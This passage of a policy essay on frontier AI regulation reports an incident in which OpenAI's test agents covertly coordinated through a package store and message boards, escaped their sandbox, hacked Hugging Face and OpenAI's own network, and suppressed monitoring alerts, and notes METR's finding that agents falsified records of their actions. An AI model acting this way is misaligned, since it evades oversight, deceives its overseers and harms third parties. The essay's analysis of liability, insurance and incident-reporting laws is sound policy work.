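| Late May | Left messages in the package store and reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Used the message board to move through the network | On-call staff looked into an automatic alert and let the test continue |
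| 4–8 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Closed one route, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | Did not detect it |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research network | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests, traced the attack and disclosed it |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI's staff did not notice the collusion for weeks. OpenAI's later account is more troubling, because some staff had noticed by late May. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was so unaware of its part in the break-in that on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask about its own data.

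The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The damage was substantial for an accident but ordinary for computer crime. California has since sued OpenAI over it.

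OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. But the agents wrote openly about attacking other people's systems, so even a fairly simple monitor could have detected their plans.

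### Can careful organisations prevent such accidents?

Long before AI agents existed, sociologists debated whether careful people can run dangerous technology safely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, because small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand, often because one part does several jobs. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next too fast for people to step in. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, so people usually have time to fix a problem in one department before it affects others. A dam is tightly coupled, but its engineers understand how it can fail.

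His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

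OpenAI's package store fits this description well. It delivered software, had its own internet connection and let agents see traces of one another's activity. None of these features was alarming by itself, but together they let the agents communicate with each other and reach the internet. Less than three days passed between the first message on the new board and the attack.

Perrow's theory implies that standards requiring extra safety devices can make a system more dangerous, because each device adds new ways for things to interact. For example, the secrets that agents read at OpenAI included credentials for the company's own security monitoring. A follower of Perrow would prefer rules that make systems simpler and slower, such as physically separating tests from the internet, running fewer agents at once and requiring a person's approval before a test resumes. Where the worst possible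 accident is intolerable, Perrow would give up the technology, as he recommended for nuclear power.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which do dangerous work with remarkably few disasters. The group called them high-reliability organisations. Such organisations train constantly, have people check one another's work and encourage staff to admit mistakes. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank. For example, a junior sailor who sees something wrong on a carrier's deck can stop a landing.

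On this view, standards should cover the organisation as much as the machine. They should specify who watches a test, who can stop it, and how a worried engineer can get the attention of someone with authority. OpenAI's own remedies are mostly organisational. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this rule had been in place on 27 June, the people on call might well have stopped the test.

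Neither school has won the argument. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American military's handling of nuclear weapons. He expected to find a model of reliability but found a series of near-accidents, some of which the organisations had covered up or misunderstood, and he ended up closer to Perrow's view. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, has argued that even Three Mile Island was less mysterious than Perrow made it seem. The same type of valve had stuck at another plant 18 months earlier, and nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island's operators.

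The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides. Better communication inside OpenAI would probably have prevented it, as Hopkins would expect. But after the security team closed the route it knew about in early July, the agents found another on the day the store came back, which fits Perrow's view much better. The Berkeley examples may also be too optimistic a guide for AI. The US Navy has been landing aircraft on ships for about a century, and it can train for another month without losing customers to a competitor. AI developers replace their systems every few months and have close competitors.

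### From a break-in to a catastrophe

None of these accidents came close to the 50 deaths or injuries, or the $1 billion of damage, in Anthropic's draft bill. Anyone who uses them to argue for standards against catastrophe therefore has to explain how a similar accident could do far more harm.

Sceptics can make a good case that such failures couldn't cause a disaster. Testers had asked these models to hack, removed their safeguards and often set them problems with no solution. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could be more than a hundred times lower when it repeated the ExploitGym test with the set-up and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. Ordinary defences also worked. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and Hugging Face disclosed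 the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The agents were trying to get high test scores, so they had no particular reason to attack a power grid or a virus laboratory. On this reading, developers should build better sandboxes, and they hardly need a law to make them do so, since the agents broke into OpenAI as well.

Other people see near misses of the kind that made flying safe. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a hillside in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential service to which anyone in aviation could report near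 misses. The service is based on the idea that near misses and crashes usually have the same causes, and that the difference between them is often luck.

AISI's account of its own incident supports this reading. It reported that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. A more trusting maintainer might have let malicious code into software that other people rely on. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators of the OpenAI incident calls it a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. One reason to take that seriously is that METR found agents researching how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. If agents get better at this, people may not learn of the next near miss.

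The safeguards were off in these accidents, but that is also less reassuring than it sounds. A developer's newest and most capable models spend their first months inside the company, where staff test them with safeguards off. Rules that apply only at release would have prevented none of these accidents, so the accidents are better evidence for standards on internal testing than for standards on release.

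The lack of a catastrophe so far tells us little by itself. The OpenAI and AISI incidents and Anthropic's four make six. If each had independently had a 39% chance of ending in catastrophe, all six would still have ended harmlessly about one time in twenty. Nobody thinks the chance was nearly that high, but that judgment rests almost entirely on what is known about the incidents, rather than on how many ended harmlessly. Near misses can't give us the probability either, because AI has had no catastrophes to compare them with, whereas aviation has had enough crashes to show how often a given kind of near miss becomes one.

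Agents could cause a worse accident of this type if they had access to something more dangerous than a code library, such as the controls of a chemical plant, or if they could keep running after people tried to switch them off. Such access becomes more likely as companies give agents longer tasks with less supervision. OpenAI is referring to agents that people can't switch off when it calls the incident a warning that loss of control is now possible. That seems a fair description of the trend, though the agents in July stopped when OpenAI ended their runs.

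Near misses are useful only if people learn the right lesson from them. In 2026, OpenAI took another unreleased model offline after the model got round its restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the decision but argues that a developer who fixes each failure as it appears, and leaves alone the underlying tendency to finish the task whatever the consequences, is only delaying a disaster. The rebuilt package store is a small example of what he fears.

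Learning also depends on disclosure, where AI is far behind aviation. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents using an outside site as another message board. The investigators from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But they also acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

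METR now wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its root causes, including the training runs that may have encouraged it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has to a wreck. The commenter wanted legislators to consider requiring it if companies would not agree.

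## Why not leave safety to the companies, the courts and society's defences?

OpenAI had good business reasons to keep its agents out of its own network, even without a law requiring it. Most companies have similar reasons to be careful, so economists do not think the size of a possible harm is enough to justify regulation. A dam failure could destroy a town, but an owner who would have to pay for all the damage already has a strong motive to maintain the dam. Supporters of standards therefore have to show why frontier developers, left alone, would take less care than the danger warrants.

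### Costs that fall on other people

One reason is that much of the harm would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people other than those who decide on the activity. If a chatbot gives an accountant bad tax advice, the accountant can cancel the subscription, and the developer loses money. People who fall ill in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's help can't put that pressure on the developer if they aren't its customers. Bengio and colleagues give a more everyday example, intimate images that people make of others without their consent. The images harm the person shown in them, but the developer's customer is the person who made them.

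Another reason is that developers know more about the safety of their models than outsiders do. Customers can see a model's price and speed, but not how thoroughly the developer tested it for rare failures. A developer that spends six more months on testing can't easily charge more for the model, because a careless rival can make the same promises. Developers can also keep accidents secret. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

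The judgment-proof problem also weakens liability. A company is judgment-proof when it owns too little to compensate its victims in full. If a company worth $20 billion does $100 billion of damage, it loses $20 billion, the same as if it had done only $20 billion of damage. Its owners therefore have no financial reason to prevent the other $80 billion. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), empirical studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of this effect.

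Markets give developers a reason to prevent many ordinary failures. Businesses won't give an agent access to their accounts if it sometimes deletes them, and *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI systems, notes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures as a reason to choose them. A damaged reputation can also cost a company's owners far more than any court would award. The threat of that loss deters companies even though the victims get none of the money.

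But an incident at one company can damage the reputations of others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock-market listing, warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business. Each developer therefore bears part of the harm from its rivals' carelessness and gets only part of the benefit of its own care. Rivalry adds to the problem, because a developer that spends time on safety can lose its lead.

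Customers sometimes also give companies a reason to weaken safeguards against misuse, because those safeguards make a model refuse some honest requests. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology in Fable 5, professional biologists had a reason to switch to a competitor's model. Market pressure is therefore much better at preventing products that fail their users than products that work well for malicious users.

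### A precaution the developer would refuse

Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $200 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected harm falls from $1 billion to $500 million, so society gains $500 million for the $200 million spent. But if the developer can lose at most $20 billion, its own expected loss falls only from $200 million to $100 million. It would be spending $200 million to save $100 million, so it declines, even if its managers fully understand the risk.

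The developer will pay for the precaution only if it has more than $40 billion at stake, since 0.5% of $40 billion is $200 million. That assumes the victims always win in court. If they often can't show who harmed them, the developer needs even more at stake:

| Most the developer can lose | Chance that victims make it pay | What the precaution saves the developer | Does it spend the $200 million? |
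|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | $100 million | No |
| $40 billion | 100% | $200 million | Indifferent |
| $100 billion | 100% | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | 50% | $250 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | 30% | $150 million | No |

The largest real developers have much more than $20 billion to lose. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and an expected market value of more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such a company could pay for a $100 billion disaster, so the judgment-proof problem would not stop it from taking this precaution. But a biological attack that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion of harm, at $10 million a death, which is about ten times what the company might be worth. The judgment-proof argument is therefore strong for pandemics and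 weak for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, at least when the developer is rich. For smaller developers, much less harm would exceed what they could pay.

### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Liability makes people pay for harm after they cause it, while regulation requires precautions beforehand. Shavell identified four factors that help determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

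Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets companies choose their own precautions. Developers know more about their models than any government department does, which counts against detailed rules on how to build them. But dangerous abilities sometimes surprise developers too, and governments know more about some things that matter, such as which terrorist groups are interested in biology. This division of knowledge therefore favours rules that make developers look for dangers and report them, such as testing requirements, over rules that prescribe a design.

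Developers' limited ability to pay for harm is a reason to regulate them, but only when the harm could exceed their wealth. As the $10 trillion example shows, even the richest developers could cause more harm than they could pay for. If standards covered only smaller harms, developers' limited ability to pay would give little reason to have them.

Another argument for regulation is that developers may escape lawsuits, especially when their models are misused. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. An accident inside a developer's own systems usually leaves records, and OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model leaves no record with the developer, and the victims may never learn which model it was. Even if they do, the developer can argue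 that the criminal caused the harm, and courts will have to decide how much weight to give that argument. Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation. Courts need to act only when something goes wrong, while regulators have to be funded every year and every company has to comply, including those that would never have hurt anyone. Frontier AI is cheaper to regulate than most industries, though, because so few companies build the leading models. The bigger burden may fall on users, who have to wait longer for a model or find that it refuses more of their requests. That burden varies a lot between standards. Users would barely notice a duty to report incidents,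 but they could lose a great deal if a useful model were banned from release.

For catastrophic harm, then, two of the factors favour regulation fairly clearly, and the other two mostly bear on what kind of regulation to use. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape paying damages. Combining them also allows a fairly modest minimum standard, since the threat of damages gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it.

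### Raising the amount at stake

If developers take too little care because they have too little to lose, a government could try to increase their losses from a failure. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates how large the increase would have to be in a model of two developers racing to deploy a powerful system. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *p* the system works, and the first to deploy wins a prize *V*. Otherwise it fails and each developer loses *D*. The expected payoff is therefore *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* for the first to deploy and −(1 − *p*)*D* for the other.

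A developer faces the same expected loss whether it is first or second, so the loss drops out when it compares the two. A developer that fears losing the race therefore deploys as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/*p*, however large *D* is. If it counted both developers' losses, it would wait until *V* exceeded [*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*]/*p*. Tan shows that charging the first developer a penalty of 2*D* if its system fails raises its threshold to exactly that level. In this model, 2*D* is the total harm, *D* for each developer. If bystanders also suffer, the penalty must cover their losses too, by the same reasoning.

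For example, suppose that deployment costs $10 billion, the system has a 90% chance of working, and a failure would cost each developer $50 billion. Without a penalty, a developer deploys once the prize reaches $11.1 billion, though it should wait until the prize reaches $22.2 billion. A penalty of $50 billion is too small but still helps, because it raises the developer's threshold to $16.7 billion. A penalty of $100 billion raises it to $22.2 billion.

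Tan acknowledges that no company could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks that liability works best for disasters that society survives. Tan also wants developers to deposit the money before deployment and to forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. The deposit can be much smaller because the forfeit doesn't depend on a disaster. For example, a developer that was certain to forfeit $10 billion would wait as long as one with a 10% chance of losing $100 billion. But somebody would have to decide what the certificate required, so the scheme would be a safety standard enforced by a fine. A developer that expected to lose everything by coming second might still deploy without a certificate and pay the fine.

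Compulsory insurance is another way to make developers take account of harm they couldn't pay for. In the earlier example, an insurer that covered the full $100 billion and priced the policy at the expected loss would charge $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. The developer would then save $500 million by spending $200 million. Any cover above $40 billion would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile. The government would have to require the insurance because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains, a judgment-proof company has no interest in insuring against losses it would never have to pay.

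The insurer also has to know whether the developer took the precaution. If the premium is the same either way, a fully insured developer saves nothing by taking it. Its incentive is then even weaker than with no insurance, when it would have saved $100 million. *Operational Agency* argues that insurers could price AI risks if they had concrete, auditable criteria, but someone has to supply those, as with Tan's certificate.

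Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a liability scheme modelled on the one for nuclear power. Developers would have to carry insurance. They would be strictly liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove negligence, but the liability would be capped. It would cover events that could easily have caused a catastrophe as well as those that did. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules, but does not regard insurance as a substitute for regulation.

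American nuclear operators have had a version of this arrangement since 1957. They now buy private insurance and share the cost of any larger accident among themselves, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. That is well short of the $40 billion a developer needs to have at stake in the invented example.

AI developers cannot currently buy enough insurance to cover very large harms. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead. That might help OpenAI pay a judgment, but it would not increase the total that OpenAI could lose. Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance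 Question*. Insurance may still improve how developers handle moderate risks, and the market may grow, since cyber insurance also took years to develop.

Who is liable may also matter less than one would expect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to companies that build products on it. Making the developer liable gives it a direct reason to get those companies to invest in safety, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which weakens their ability to invest. In one version of the model, the developer passes the cost on through higher fees, and safety investment doesn't change.

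### California v. OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in is now a test of what courts can do. On 16 November 2026 California became the first state to sue OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) and counts it as one of 80 known incidents.

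The suit relies on California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance doctrine, which covers conduct that endangers the public. Bonta wants penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

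Liability should work unusually well in this case, because the company responsible, OpenAI, is known and rich and has published a detailed account of what happened. Even so, the state did not sue until four months after the attack, and it would be hard to calculate how much profit OpenAI made from testing an unreleased model. The court order could matter more than the money. But a judge who orders OpenAI to test its models safely has to decide what safe testing involves, which is a regulator's job, and the order would bind only OpenAI.

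The case also gives developers a reason to publish less, because their reports could be used against them. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. If the law required every developer to report such incidents, a company could no longer protect itself by keeping quiet.

Other plaintiffs want the courts to go much further. On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they also rely on the unfair-competition law and claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models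 without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

In these cases the plaintiffs want judges to prevent future harm, much as a licensing authority would. Courts can do this under existing general laws, which is an advantage when Congress hasn't acted. But they depend on the disputes people bring them, and they have no permanent technical staff. The nonprofits' suit would halt five companies and leave every other developer free to continue.

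### Society's own defences

Many people would put less effort into controlling developers and more into making society harder to hurt. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and proposes making it the central goal of AI policy. This could mean patching software faster, monitoring sewage for new viruses or preparing hospitals to work without their computers.

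Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected part of a broad portfolio of defences. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, society needs defences that work no matter whose model an attacker uses.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, sets out the case against stronger controls. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed at enormous cost. Governments could do this because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no similar bottleneck, and rival states can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to license releases and restrict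 open-weight models, and then do the same for the next powerful technology. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures where they would stop. They also object that limits on release burden companies that make useful tools, and their honest customers, to stop a few criminals.

These are good arguments against trying to keep capabilities scarce indefinitely, but they are much weaker against requiring developers to monitor their own tests, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree. They argue in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that companies should be liable for what their agents do and that standards for how AI companies organise themselves should be a key way to control the pace of frontier development. The earlier essay also accepts that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. Kapoor and Narayanan,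 who make the case for resilience most fully, would therefore use it in place of most restrictions on release but alongside developers' other duties.

Strong enough defences could make some standards unnecessary. If better defences cut the harm in the invented example from $100 billion to $50 billion, the $200 million precaution still saves society $250 million. If they cut it below $40 billion, the precaution costs more than it saves. Defences seem more likely to replace standards for hacking than for biology, because software patches take less time to produce than vaccines.

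Resilience also has an incentive problem, since whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* gives pandemics as an example. A 2019 report estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person a year, or about $8 billion to $16 billion worldwide. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended improvements since 2009, but governments never carried out most of those improvements. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is because voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation.

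The same may be happening with AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", but more than 50 experts consulted for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* could not fully agree on what AI resilience means.

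OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared resilience to the better roads, seat-belt laws and traffic laws that made driving safer, according to the Los Angeles Times. The comparison is fair, but governments also regulated the manufacturers, including by requiring them to fit seat belts.

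## What do governments now require, and which harms do the laws name?

Three American states and the European Union now have laws aimed at the most capable AI models. The laws mostly require developers to describe how they handle dangers and to report serious incidents, which is much lighter regulation than car manufacturers face. The drafters had both misuse and accidents in mind, but the legal definitions don't follow that distinction exactly, and they leave out some of the harms that the evidence suggests are most likely.

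### How misuse and accident entered the law

*California SB 53* (2025) is the oldest of the three state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In its opening findings, the legislature expresses concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then rewrote to match California's law. The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026.

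All three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
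- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Helping with a weapon is misuse, and evading control is usually an accident. Unsupervised crime can be either, since a thief might send an agent to rob a bank or an agent might break in without being told to.

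The definition leaves a gap for hacking. Suppose a gang uses a model to write exploits, chooses every target itself and shuts down several hospitals, killing 60 people. Because the gang supervised the attack and used none of the listed kinds of weapon, the incident probably falls outside the definition, however many people die. Yet the evidence that models help attackers is clearest for hacking. A sufficiently damaging attack would be more likely to meet the definition if the gang left nearly all the work to agents, as one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did.

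The states also exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form, which turns the marginal-risk objection into law. But the information has to be available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model, or one anybody can download, gives the same answers.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and covers more kinds of harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, models that escape human control, harmful manipulation, and damage to fundamental rights. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for any of these.

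Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation, helped lead the drafting of its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

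### The four laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | All developers of such models |
| Harm named | Help with weapons, unsupervised crime, evading control | Same | Same | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation, threats to fundamental rights |
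| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | Same | Same | No figure |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | As California, but with no whistleblower section; also register and pay towards the regulator's costs | As California; also register, pay fees and hire an independent auditor every year | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; under the Code, send a report to the AI Office before release |
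| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

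Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the Illinois, California and New York laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* highlights the main difference, which is that Illinois requires an audit and the other two states do not. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

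The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether the model is safe. In all three states, each developer writes its own framework, which sets the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the developer's response when a model reaches one. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to keep the framework vague. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop training when a model passes a named test. Publication reduces this incentive somewhat, because outsiders can compare frameworks, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

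The state fines are tiny for a large company. In the invented example, the precaution costs $200 million and saves the developer only $100 million, so a $3 million fine would not persuade the developer to take it. The EU can fine far more, since 3% of a worldwide turnover of $20 billion is $600 million. That would be enough if the developer were sure of having to pay it. Smaller companies that train a frontier model have to report incidents in all three states, but the penalty sections apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

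### An invented incident

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer confirms that one of its agents broke into the control system of a German electricity network and wrecked several large transformers. The agent was working unsupervised for a customer and broke in to get past an obstacle. The attack killed twelve people and caused $1.4 billion in damage. The developer has $20 billion in revenue, trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, does business in all three states and the EU, and has signed the Code.

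Twelve deaths are well below the states' figure, but the damage exceeds $1 billion and the agent carried out a cyberattack without oversight. The developer therefore has a "critical safety incident" to report, assuming that the risk was foreseeable. That the harm happened in Germany makes no difference to the definition in any of the three states. These are the deadlines:

| Deadline | Who receives the report | Reason |
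|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. on 2 March | A police or public safety authority | All three states allow 24 hours if the incident still puts people in imminent danger |
| 3 March | The EU's AI Office | The Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 9 a.m. on 4 March | New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Both states allow 72 hours |
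| 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | California allows 15 days |

The two-day limit applies to serious and irreversible disruption, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer must then update the AI Office every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

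If the damage were only $400 million, the harm would be too small to count as catastrophic in any of the states. The developer might still have to report it, because "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" is a critical safety incident however few people it hurts. The state laws don't define loss of control, so the developer's lawyers might argue that the agent was not out of control but only pursuing its customer's task too zealously. If a criminal had directed the agent at every step, the developer would probably have nothing to report to the states, but it would still have to tell the EU about the deaths and the disruption.

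After an incident, the state laws require a developer only to file its reports on time and follow its own framework. The developer doesn't have to withdraw the model, though victims can still sue. The public may not hear about the reports, because all three states exempt them from their public records laws. The states will instead publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

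The laws are weakest on near misses, which are the only kind of AI accident so far. Most kinds of critical safety incident require someone to be hurt or a catastrophic risk to have come true. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it does. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it is not surprising that California's law did not require OpenAI to report it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

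### From disclosure to permission

The state laws are disclosure rules, which let the developer decide whether to release a model but require it to tell others how it decided. They don't give anyone else the power to refuse the release, as a permission rule would. A developer could publish an assessment that its new model poses a serious catastrophic risk and release it the same day without breaking any of these laws, as long as its own framework allowed the release.

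The EU is somewhere in between. A developer that follows the Code sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks before release, but does not have to wait for approval. The European Commission can then test the model itself and restrict access to it, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It has started with milder measures, and on 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. If the answers are inadequate, it can run its own evaluation.

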